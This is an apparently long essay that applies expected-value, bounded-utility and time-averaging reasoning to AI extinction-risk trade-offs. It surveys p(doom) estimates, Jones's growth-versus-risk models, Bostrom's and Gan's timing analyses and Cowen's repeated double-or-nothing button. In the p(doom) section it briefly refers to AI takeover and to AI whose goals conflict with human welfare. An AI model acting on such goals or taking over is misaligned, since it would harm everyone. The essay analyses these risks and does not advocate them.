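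Gambles do have consequences, but a gamble can affect the rest of your life without being repeated. Suppose you lose 90% of your wealth once, and what remains grows by 2% a year forever. You will need about 116 years to recover, yet your long-run growth rate is 2%, the same as if you had lost nothing. Over unlimited time, no single gamble short of ruin changes the growth rate. To judge one by its growth rate, you have to imagine a series of similar gambles that may never take place.

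The argument also works for gambles that differ, as long as there are many of them. Ziemba's simulation mixed five kinds of bet, with chances of winning from 19% to 57%. If hundreds of independent gambles each multiply wealth by a moderate amount, good and bad luck largely cancel out in the average logarithmic growth, even if no gamble is repeated. A person can therefore treat many investment and insurance decisions as parts of one long series.

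Long-run growth is a poor guide when one gamble is much larger than the rest. Suppose Kelly's gambler has $100,000 and expects to make another 100 of his usual bets. Someone offers him a single coin toss that will either multiply his wealth by 10,000 or divide it by 1,000. The toss raises the expected logarithm of his wealth, so by the log criterion he should accept. He has an even chance of ending up with a billion dollars or $100. If he loses, his next 100 bets will typically turn the $100 into only about $749, and recovering the loss would take about 340 bets at his usual rate of growth. He might still want to accept, but long-run growth doesn't settle the choice, because his later bets are too few and too small to offset a loss. Peters conceded this about Menger's game when he left a once-in-a-lifetime offer to the player's judgement.

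## Which AI-risk arguments depend on tiny probabilities or unbounded value?

Many arguments for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe use ordinary probabilities and count only people alive today. Others start from a very small change in the risk and usually need a large but not unlimited future. An argument needs unbounded value only when its probability is so small that no value below a moderate ceiling could make up for it.

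### What each argument assumes

The simplest argument is that an AI catastrophe is fairly likely and would kill people who are alive now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes this argument, citing experts who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10% and asking how governments should respond even if the risk is "only" that high. Doctors and insurers routinely deal with probabilities of this size. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation.

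Even if the total risk is 10%, one person or one grant can change it very little, so the case for donating usually depends on how many lives the future could hold. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* quotes a 2013 claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That is a change of one in 100 million, so the claim assumes at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, according to the essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*.

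The most extreme case is *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to create a vast number of happy lives by magic in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if value has no upper limit, a big enough promise seems to justify handing over the wallet. Bigger promises may be less believable, but they make the offer worse only if the probability that the stranger can create N lives falls faster than 1/N. Nothing guarantees that a reasonable person's probabilities fall that fast, and someone with a bounded utility function doesn't need them to.

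### Lowering the risk by one in a billion

Suppose a project lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a billion. Its value depends on what we count. The last column below shows the most the project could cost while doing as much good per dollar as a bednet charity that saves a life for $4,000, the price that *Some thoughts on fanaticism* assumes.

| What we count | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Highest competitive cost |
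|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 8 billion | 8 | $32,000 |
| All outcomes, capped at 100 times the present population | at most 800 billion | at most 800 | $3.2 million |
| Future people, with no cap | 10¹⁶ | 10 million | $40 billion |

The cap lowers the project's value at least 12,500-fold, but can still leave it a hundred times higher than if we counted only present people. If anything, the table understates the capped project's value relative to saving a life today because, as Tarsney points out, a cap lowers the value of saving that life too.

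Greaves and MacAskill use larger changes in risk. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, they think even conservative estimates imply that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk by about one in 100,000. Counting only present people, this would save 80,000 lives in expectation, whereas bednets would save 250,000 for the same money. But the AI safety spending does more good if humanity's survival is worth just over three times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, which is far below the cap in the table.

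The essay also imagines an independent researcher whose work lowers the risk by one in 10²⁰. With 10²⁴ future beings at stake, the work would be worth 10,000 lives, but under the cap it would be worth less than a hundred-millionth of one life. This argument has the same form as the previous one, but it works only if the value scale is enormous or unlimited. The essay's anonymous writer would treat the researcher's chance of success as zero.

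An estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives also assumes that humanity will survive long after the AI danger has passed. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a model in which extinction risk works like a discount rate on the future. If an extinction risk of 0.1% a year remains whatever we do about AI, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years, or 100 billion lives at 10 billion a century. The one-in-a-billion project then saves only 100 lives in expectation, even without a cap. We therefore gain less by removing one danger if we think the rest of the future is more dangerous.

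A cap also affects what matters about the long-term future. Bostrom has suggested that people who care equally about all times should focus only on existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects this because many actions can improve the long-term future in other ways. It argues that such a narrow focus would make sense if likely futures were sharply divided in value. A low cap would create this division by itself. If every future with more than 800 billion lives has the same value, there is little reason to care which of them we get, as long as humanity survives.

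### How likely do people think an AI catastrophe is?

Estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which people in the field call *p(doom)*, range from nearly zero to nearly one. The researchers' figures below come from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). The figures for superforecasters and the forecasting site Metaculus come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, updated April 2026).

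| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,500 AI researchers, survey published in 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong record of short-term prediction) | Extinction from AI | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean 5%, of which AI accounts for about 3 points |
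| 59 people attending a summit on existential security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

Individual experts disagree even more. In Growiec and Prettner's list, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, while Yoshua Bengio puts it at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%.

The superforecasters took part in a 2022 tournament that also recruited experts on various global risks. Its organisers report in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction from AI alone, the forecasts ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

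Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" only for literal extinction while others include lesser disasters, and that no scientific method can settle the odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey of researchers says that answers also change with apparently unimportant differences in how the survey frames a question.

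The choice of respondents can also bias the results. People who attend a summit on existential security are likely to be more worried than most. Metaculus may have the opposite bias, because if forecasters wrongly predict survival, nobody will be left to care about their scores. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also mentions critics who think that speculative scenarios draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This criticism is mainly about priorities and isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

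A single percentage can also hide disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen. Growiec and Prettner break it down as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ that its goals start out well but it can't correct them when they later go wrong. Someone who assigns 50% to each step gets a p(doom) of 19%. Someone who is sure that such AI will arrive, but assigns 30% each to takeover and initial misalignment and 50% to p₄, gets about 20%. They nearly agree on p(doom), but the first should care more about whether such AI arrives.

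None of the figures in the table is tiny. Even a 0.38% risk to 8 billion people means about 30 million expected deaths. Someone who accepts the tournament's lowest forecasts, around one in a million, would find it much harder to make the case for reducing AI risk by counting only people alive today.

### Is working on AI risk like wearing a seat belt?

Even if the risk of extinction from AI is high, one person may be able to do little to reduce it. Someone could think extinction is 10% likely and still call it fanatical to devote a career to lowering that probability by one in a million.

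Greaves and MacAskill answer that trying to affect the very long-term future shouldn't count as fanatical, because they think we can do so with probabilities well above one in a million. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries a risk of death of about one in a million, yet nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports and criticises this argument.

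The essay replies that fastening a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas a fanatic will give up any amount for a long shot. If a life is worth $10 million, a common figure in US policy, then removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10. That outweighs the trouble of fastening a belt, so the decision makes sense with an ordinary, limited value on life. The comparison is a good answer to people who would ignore one-in-a-million chances altogether, but it doesn't support arguments that need 10²⁴ future beings.

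The essay's other objection is that the size of the risk depends on how we divide up the driving. The risk in a single mile is about one in 500 million. A driver who ignored probabilities that small would not wear a seat belt on any one-mile trip, even over 500 such trips. The essay therefore suggests judging the habit as a whole, since the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100. Similarly, a $10 donation might be part of a trillion-dollar effort that noticeably lowers extinction risk.

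A commenter on the essay distinguishes wearing a seat belt from working on AI safety. If you talk yourself out of wearing a seat belt today, you will probably do the same tomorrow, and so take on the lifetime risk. But you have little influence over what the rest of humanity spends on AI safety, so you could always wear a seat belt and still ignore your own tiny effect on extinction risk. This seems right to me for a small donor acting alone, but less convincing for a government or a large foundation, whose decisions can make up a noticeable part of the total effort.

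### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Economists have mostly studied AI risks that nobody would call tiny. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Jones gives death a utility of zero, so the problem is to choose the T that maximises

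e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

u(c)/(u′(c) × c) < g/δ

In Jones's model, society should stop using AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so the threshold is 10. The value is now about 6 in the United States, where policy implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them.

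With logarithmic utility, this value rises very slowly, reaching 10 only after consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years and produces the one-in-three risk mentioned earlier. With η = 2 in the isoelastic family, utility has a ceiling, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%, so society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

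If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the condition falls to 5, and it is best not to start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. The answer can therefore depend as much on a guess about the risk as on the shape of the utility function.

In a second model, AI poses a single, immediate risk of extinction but permanently speeds up growth if humanity survives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the largest extinction risk worth taking, and also considers a singularity that immediately makes consumption infinite.

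| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

A utility function with η = 1.01 is almost logarithmic but has a ceiling at about 18 times today's utility. A planner with this function would still accept a 93% chance of extinction in exchange for a singularity. With η = 2, the ceiling is only a sixth above today's utility, so even infinite consumption can't justify much risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how far today's utility is below the ceiling, not merely on whether a ceiling exists.

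Lower mortality matters so much because the utility function flattens as consumption rises, but not as lives get longer. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. After Jones's discounting, this is worth a third more years of life, which by itself justifies a 25% risk of extinction.

Jones's utility functions limit how good one year of one person's life can be, but not how many people there are or how long they live, so total value has no ceiling like the one in the one-in-a-billion example. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for a singularity at η = 2 falls to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

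These figures may be too high because, as Jones notes, the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse than that and would accept less risk.

### Later estimates of the same trade-off

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would accept far less extinction risk if utility is bounded. They suppose that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. With logarithmic utility, which is unbounded, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With bounded utility, the limit falls to 0.28% at η = 1.5 and about one in 87,000 at η = 2. They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction after a delay. At η = 1.5, the planner would build it only if the delay were at least 196 years.

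These limits are much lower than Jones's mainly because people in this model start much closer to maximum utility. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With η = 2, life today would already be 99.998% as good as it could ever be. On Jones's measure, a year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or about 430 with η = 1.5. US policy implies a value of about 6, so I trust Jones's limits more.

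Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations out and considers only people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

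(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be a third.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that society should accept a 97% risk. His more detailed models include the option of waiting while safety research makes progress, and in most of them the best delay is no more than a few years. He also considers people who value extra years less as their lives get longer. With the mild curvature he takes from health economics, the highest acceptable risk in the simple comparison would still be about 93%. With the bounded utility function from the earlier example of the devil's offers, y/(y + 100) for y years of life, it would be about 69%.

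Haggstrom strongly objects to Bostrom's approach. He cares about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out of his calculation, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Changing the utility function would not meet that requirement, because consent is separate from a good expected outcome.

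Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that someone will build it anyway. He uses a bounded utility function with η = 2 and gives no weight to future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year. In his main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income on safety throughout the decade. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

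This argument depends on the risk not being too small, but it doesn't require unbounded value or counting future people. With a ten-year risk of 0.5%, the best share to spend on safety falls to 8.3%, and Jones's formula implies that spending isn't worthwhile below a risk of about 0.24%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, spread evenly over the rest of the century, would be about 0.05% a decade. Someone who trusts that estimate could justify the spending only by counting future people or by assuming that safety spending works better than Jones does.

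Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what delaying AI could achieve. He models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, developing more capable AI and doing safety research. In his main scenario, which uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed.

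The regulator in Gan's model wants to keep the monthly risk below roughly 1% without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Without new safety research, the final AI system would pose about 57 times that risk. If safety research got all the computing power, it could halve the risk every 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling would take at least 17 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the regulator allows 12 more, which leaves enough time unless safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes.

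In one version of the plan, the company works only on safety at first and then develops its AI at the original pace, so every milestone is delayed by the same number of months. By then it has more computing power, so it can keep up that pace with a smaller share of it and put the rest into safety research. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. That reduction would save more than five billion present people in expectation, so the case for the delay doesn't require counting future generations or using an unbounded value scale. It does depend on the 75% figure, which is one group's judgment, and on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

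## What does time averaging say about AI gambles, and what must be judged first?

Suppose that pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of ending it. Each press raises the expected value by 2%, so ten presses raise it by 22%. But the world's chance of surviving all ten is only 0.12%. The expected value rises because a world that does survive is worth 1,024 times as much as before.

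Anyone who follows a single path through time should refuse to press, since pressing endlessly is certain to end in extinction. Peters and Gell-Mann's time averaging seems to handle this case easily. Real AI gambles are harder to judge because they have no stated prize or rule for repetition. People have to assume both, and reasonable assumptions can lead to opposite choices.

### Two interviews about the button

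The economist Tyler Cowen put this gamble to two leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The first was Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Bankman-Fried felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means maximising its expected value. Cowen offered him a 51% chance of a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing.

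Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths would never interact. Otherwise humanity might have colonised the second one anyway, and the prize would be worth less than a doubling. When Cowen suggested that the game would lead him into nonexistence, he replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." That is possible, but after 100 presses the chance that anything is left is about six in 10³⁰, even though the expected value has risen about sevenfold.

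Cowen repeated the question six months later in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. MacAskill pointed out that almost all value lies in the future, so doubling only today's world would add little, and Cowen agreed to double the future too. MacAskill's intuition was still to refuse. Given one galaxy full of bliss, he wouldn't stake it on an even chance of filling all 20 billion galaxies within reach. But he thought this refusal would be hard to defend, because it seems to require that the future is already close to an upper bound on value.

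How close utility must be to the ceiling before you should refuse depends on the gamble. The bounded function from the earlier examples, N/(N + 10 billion), has a ceiling of 1. Under this function, you should refuse a double-or-nothing gamble with a winning probability of p whenever present utility is above 2p − 1. For the 51% button the threshold is 0.02, so you should refuse once the future is more than 2% of the way to the ceiling. One galaxy would have to be about halfway to the ceiling for you to refuse MacAskill's own bet.

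Because MacAskill gives weight to several moral views, he wanted much better odds than 51%. Cowen offered him 90%, but with 200 presses. At those odds, refusing even one press is justified only if utility is above 80% of the ceiling, although the chance of surviving all 200 is about one in 1.4 billion.

Cowen himself would refuse because he thinks utilitarian reasoning doesn't apply at such a scale. MacAskill asked whether it stops applying at a thousand lives, a million or a billion.

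### A rule for when to use time averages

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum uses Peters's work to propose that people first ask what kind of gamble they face. If it happens only once, or if its gains and losses simply add up, they should maximise expected value. If it repeats and its gains multiply, they should look at what happens along a single path over time.

The author simulated Cowen's 90% game in 500 worlds, and the last surviving world was destroyed in round 59. By then the expected value of a world was about 10¹⁵ times its starting level, but the actual average across the 500 was zero.

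Readers of the post objected that ordinary expected utility theory gives the same answer if utility is concave. With Cramer's square root, for example, the 51% button has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for leaving the world alone. So the simulation is an argument against risk neutrality, which economists rarely assume.

The author replied that the rule lets people be risk-neutral about some decisions and cautious about others, depending on the facts of each case. This does differ from a fixed utility function, but the advice then depends on what people foresee. Someone who knows ten presses are coming should refuse the first. Someone who gets the same ten offers unexpectedly, one at a time, will treat each as a single gamble, maximise expected value and press every time. That leaves the world a 0.12% chance of survival, which is the kind of result the rule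 was meant to prevent. The author concedes that a single press remains a challenge for utilitarians.

A reader also suggested a gamble that a sensible person might accept once or twice and then stop. It has a 99% chance of multiplying your money by 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing everything. Under plain expected value, you should accept every time it is offered, whereas under the log criterion you should refuse even the first offer. With the bounded utility function x/(x + 1), where x is your money divided by the amount you started with, you should accept once, because this raises your expected utility from 0.5 to 0.99. If you win, you should refuse the next offer, because you have almost no utility left to gain.

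Another critic complained that the post doesn't define ruin clearly. For example, a gambler with an edge might take a limited amount of cash to a casino, planning to give the winnings to charity. Losing it all would end the night's play, so it counts as ruin within that problem. Yet ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles the decision well, because the gambler has a life outside the casino. To treat extinction differently, we have to say what it ends and whether anything of value continues elsewhere.

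### What is growing, and for how long?

Anyone who applies time averaging to AI must first decide which state variable to use, whether gains in it compound, whether the gamble repeats, whether extinction is final, what time horizon to use, and whose path counts. Peters and Gell-Mann could leave most of this unstated because they were writing about one person's money.

The forum post gives an example in which the choice of state variable matters a lot. Laboratories could search for the viruses most likely to cause a devastating pandemic, to prepare vaccines in advance, but a leak could start one. The author worries that funders who keep choosing such projects for their expected value could raise the risk of extinction.

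Suppose the risk of extinction is one in 1,000 a year, which gives humanity an expected 1,000 years. A virus-hunting programme has an even chance of halving the annual risk or multiplying it by 2.5.

| | Now | After a success | After a failure | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| Expected survival | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 400 years | 1,200 years |

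A funder who maximises expected survival time should pay for the programme, but one who minimises expected annual risk should not. Both have calculated correctly. They disagree about the time horizon, because the programme makes humanity less likely to be alive at any given date in the next 1,200 years and more likely at any date after that.

The log criterion gives the same answer for annual risk and expected survival time. One success and one failure multiply the annual risk by 1.25 and cut expected survival to 800 years, so a funder who expects many such programmes should refuse. The answers agree because survival time is the reciprocal of risk, and taking a reciprocal only changes the sign of a logarithm. This is an attractive feature of the logarithm, but most quantities people might care about aren't reciprocals of each other.

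If the state variable is world output or population, extinction reduces it to zero. But some utilitarians care about the total number of happy years that anyone ever lives. Extinction stops this total from rising but doesn't reduce it, so its logarithm stays finite and the log criterion no longer rejects every gamble that risks extinction.

Whether extinction is final can also depend on who else exists. Cowen asked MacAskill if we should worry less about human extinction in a universe with other intelligent species. MacAskill thought their civilisation was about as likely to be better than ours as worse. But he thinks we are probably alone in a very large region of space, so nobody would take our place.

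The forum post went further and treated the loss of humanity's future as infinite. A reader replied that the loss is infinite only if value forever grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks. Under a constant annual risk, value would have to grow exponentially forever, and the speed of light prevents that.

### When every life counts the same

Many arguments about the long-term future start from the principle that each life counts equally, however many other people exist. A project that saves 1,000 people then adds 1,000 to the total, whether the world's population is 8 billion or 10 billion. If successive projects add lives in this way, the dynamic is additive and its ergodicity transformation is linear. Maximising long-run growth then means maximising the expected number of lives, and a tiny probability of saving an enormous number can again outweigh everything else.

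We can reasonably describe populations as growing by multiplication, since people who survive may have children and a pandemic kills a share of the population instead of a fixed number. That would lead us to use the logarithm. But saving one person out of 8,000 survivors of a catastrophe would then count a million times as much as saving one person out of 8 billion. Peters could say that the logarithm measures growth and isn't meant to measure the worth of a life, but anyone who uses it to decide whom to save will still treat lives unequally.

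A concave utility function also gives up equal weight for each life, as one of the forum post's critics admits. So does any other method that makes a gamble's value depend on how many people already exist.

Whether gains compound matters even to someone who is risk-neutral. In Cowen's game, each success doubles the number of Earths. If each success added just one Earth, a risk-neutral player would press once, since a 51% chance of two Earths is worth 1.02 Earths. After a win, pressing again would stake two Earths on a 51% chance of three, which is worth only 1.53. The player should stop there, even without time averaging or a ceiling on utility.

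### One choice under three dynamics

Suppose world output is the state variable, and a government can choose between two AI policies. The cautious one raises output by 10% for certain. The ambitious one has a probability p of multiplying output by a trillion (10¹²) and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Under an additive dynamic, the ambitious policy is better if p × 10¹² is more than 0.1. Under a multiplicative dynamic, it is better if p × ln 10¹² is more than ln 1.1. Under the explosive dynamic with η = 2, whose ergodicity transformation is 1 − 1/x, the cautious policy scores 1 − 1/1.1 and the ambitious one scores almost exactly p.

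| Dynamic | Function | The long shot is better if p is above | Threshold if the prize is 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | x | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁵ |
| Multiplicative | ln x | 0.34% | 0.17% |
| Explosive | 1 − 1/x | 9.1% | 9.1% |

With a 1% chance of success, the government should choose the ambitious policy under the first two dynamics and the cautious one under the third. With a one-in-a-billion chance, it should choose the ambitious policy only under the additive dynamic. If failure meant extinction instead of no change, the two dynamics with curved utility functions would rule out the ambitious policy unless success was certain. Under the additive dynamic, whose utility function is a straight line, the government should still choose the ambitious policy at any chance of success above about one in a trillion, even when extinction is nearly certain.

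The government may not know which dynamic is right. Suppose it gives the multiplicative dynamic a 99% chance and the additive dynamic a 1% chance. The two functions have different units, so it needs an exchange rate to combine them. One natural choice is to make a small gain in output today count equally under both. The lowest acceptable p then falls from 0.34% to about one in 100 billion, because the trillion-fold prize scores so high under the additive function. Baker raised the same problem for people who are unsure whether value has a bound.

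### Could growth data settle the dynamic?

Long-run growth in the United States looks multiplicative. According to Jones, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years and is about 18 times what it was in 1870. If the growth rate depended on income, it should have drifted as people got richer.

Small departures from steady compounding matter for long shots. With η = 0.9 in the isoelastic family, growth that started at 2% would have slowed to about 1.5% after an 18-fold rise in income, and the ambitious policy would need a probability of only 0.06%. With η = 1.1, growth would have sped up to about 2.7%, and the policy would need 1%. A century and a half of data can help choose between these values, but the data cover only about four doublings of income, and multiplying output by a trillion takes about forty.

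Economists disagree about whether AI will change the pattern. Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2026), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that growth would speed up dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up growth further, but might not be enough by itself to cause such a dramatic increase.

AI laboratories already use AI to speed up their own research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops, in which advances in one field of research make other fields more productive and higher output pays for more research. New ideas also get harder to find, and growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than these diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating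 software research and 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect *weak links* to hold growth back. If a new drug takes five months of computation and five months of laboratory work, even infinitely fast computers would only halve the total time. In their historical accounts, machines' productivity at individual tasks grows at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so the slowly improving human tasks increasingly limit growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that this implies output about 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

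As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, Jones and Tonetti assume that fast tasks can't easily substitute for slow ones. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Economists can therefore look for evidence in how fast people automate the slow tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones expects rapid progress in AI to continue and still predicts modest growth in the medium term, so rapid progress doesn't settle the question.

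Even a correct growth forecast might not determine the ergodicity transformation. Peters and Adamou derive the transformation from how the size of random shocks changes with wealth, then check that average growth is consistent with it. A model that predicts only the average path leaves out the shocks. For example, two economies could both grow at 2% a year on average, one with shocks proportional to output and the other with shocks of a fixed size. With fixed-size shocks, steady percentage growth would fail that check, so there would be no exact transformation.

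Peters and Gell-Mann also treat the dynamic as outside our control: "we do not get to choose the mode of repetition." This is reasonable for an investor, who can't change how markets work. But a government deciding whether to let AI take over research may be choosing between exponential and explosive growth. The dynamic is then part of the choice, so it can't be fixed beforehand as the standard for judging the options.

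If growth explodes within six years, a government that reviews its AI policy once a year would make only about six decisions before the model breaks down, which is too few for a time average.

The choice of utility function matters most for the largest prizes. Jones shows that if death has a finite value and utility is logarithmic, a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity, a result he finds unappealing. If extinction is instead treated as zero inside the logarithm, the expected logarithm has no definite value, as in Menger's game at the ruin price.

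For modest gains, the shape of the utility function hardly matters. Suppose AI adds 4% to output by 2040, or about 0.3% a year. Under Jones's condition, and with a year of life worth six years of consumption, starting to use the AI is worthwhile only if the yearly extinction risk is below about one in 2,000. This threshold holds for every utility function Jones considers, because he fits them all to the same present value of life.

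The risk from AI still deserves concern even if growth is slow. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. Higher growth requires automating nearly all the weak links, but someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one, for example by using AI to hack a virology laboratory.

### Whose path, and who shares the risk?

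People who face the same AI risk may have very different amounts to gain. In Jones's simple model with logarithmic utility, an average American should reject an AI that brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction. Someone who consumes a tenth as much has more to gain. By the same formula, that person should want to run the AI for about 13 years, which would almost quadruple their consumption at a total extinction risk of 23%. Both people would die in the same catastrophe, so society can't give each of them the policy they prefer. Time averaging follows a single path through time, so it doesn't determine how to weigh one person's growth against another's.

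Peters and Gell-Mann's exception for large groups that pool their winnings describes AI safety research fairly well. Suppose donors fund 10,000 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. About 100 projects will succeed, very probably between 80 and 120, so the risk will fall by about one percentage point. Everyone benefits from each success, including the donors whose own projects failed. Expected value is therefore a good guide for this community even if nobody repeats the gamble.

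Pooling doesn't help enough when the chance of success is extremely small. If each project had a one-in-a-million chance of success, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of the 10,000 worked. The community would need to fund millions of projects to rely on the average, and if the chance were one in 10²⁰, it could never fund enough.

The projects also have to fail independently. Suppose all 10,000 depend on the same assumption about how advanced AI will work, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 2% chance of success; otherwise, none can succeed. The expected number of successes is still 100, but the actual number will be either about 200 or zero.

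Shared risk makes the greatest difference when extinction is at stake, as a change to Cowen's game shows. Suppose each Earth has its own button and presses it once a round. A success turns one Earth into two, each with a button of its own, and a failure destroys only the Earth that pressed. The expected number of Earths still rises by 2% a round. Let q be the chance that all the Earths descended from a single one eventually disappear. Either the first Earth fails at once, or it succeeds and both of its successors' lines die out later, so

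q = 0.49 + 0.51q²

The relevant solution is q = 0.49/0.51, or about 96%. One Earth therefore has about a 4% chance of founding a line that lasts forever, and with 100 Earths there is a 98% chance that at least one line does. In Cowen's version, where a single toss decides for every Earth at once, the chance is zero no matter how many Earths there are.

One reader of the forum post draws a similar lesson from biology, where a small population can die out from bad luck that a large, varied one would survive. The reader suggests that several different advanced AIs might be safer than one. That is right if each failure does only local damage. But if any one of 100 independent systems could kill everyone, and each had a 1% chance of doing so, the total risk would be about 63%, compared with 1% if the systems shared the same flaws and always failed together.

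People can sometimes limit a shared risk by moving slowly. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that gradual adoption of a transformative technology may be best for society when its harms are uncertain and its developers don't bear all of them. This resembles Kelly's advice to bet only part of your capital. Gradual adoption works for harms that people can notice and reverse, such as lost jobs or unreliable services. It gives less protection against an AI that could cause extinction even in a small trial, because that trial would put everything at stake.

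### Is a dynamic easier to justify than a ceiling?

For one person's wealth, a dynamic is easier to justify than a bound on utility, because we can check whether a household lives on wages or investments but can't look up the greatest utility its members could ever have.

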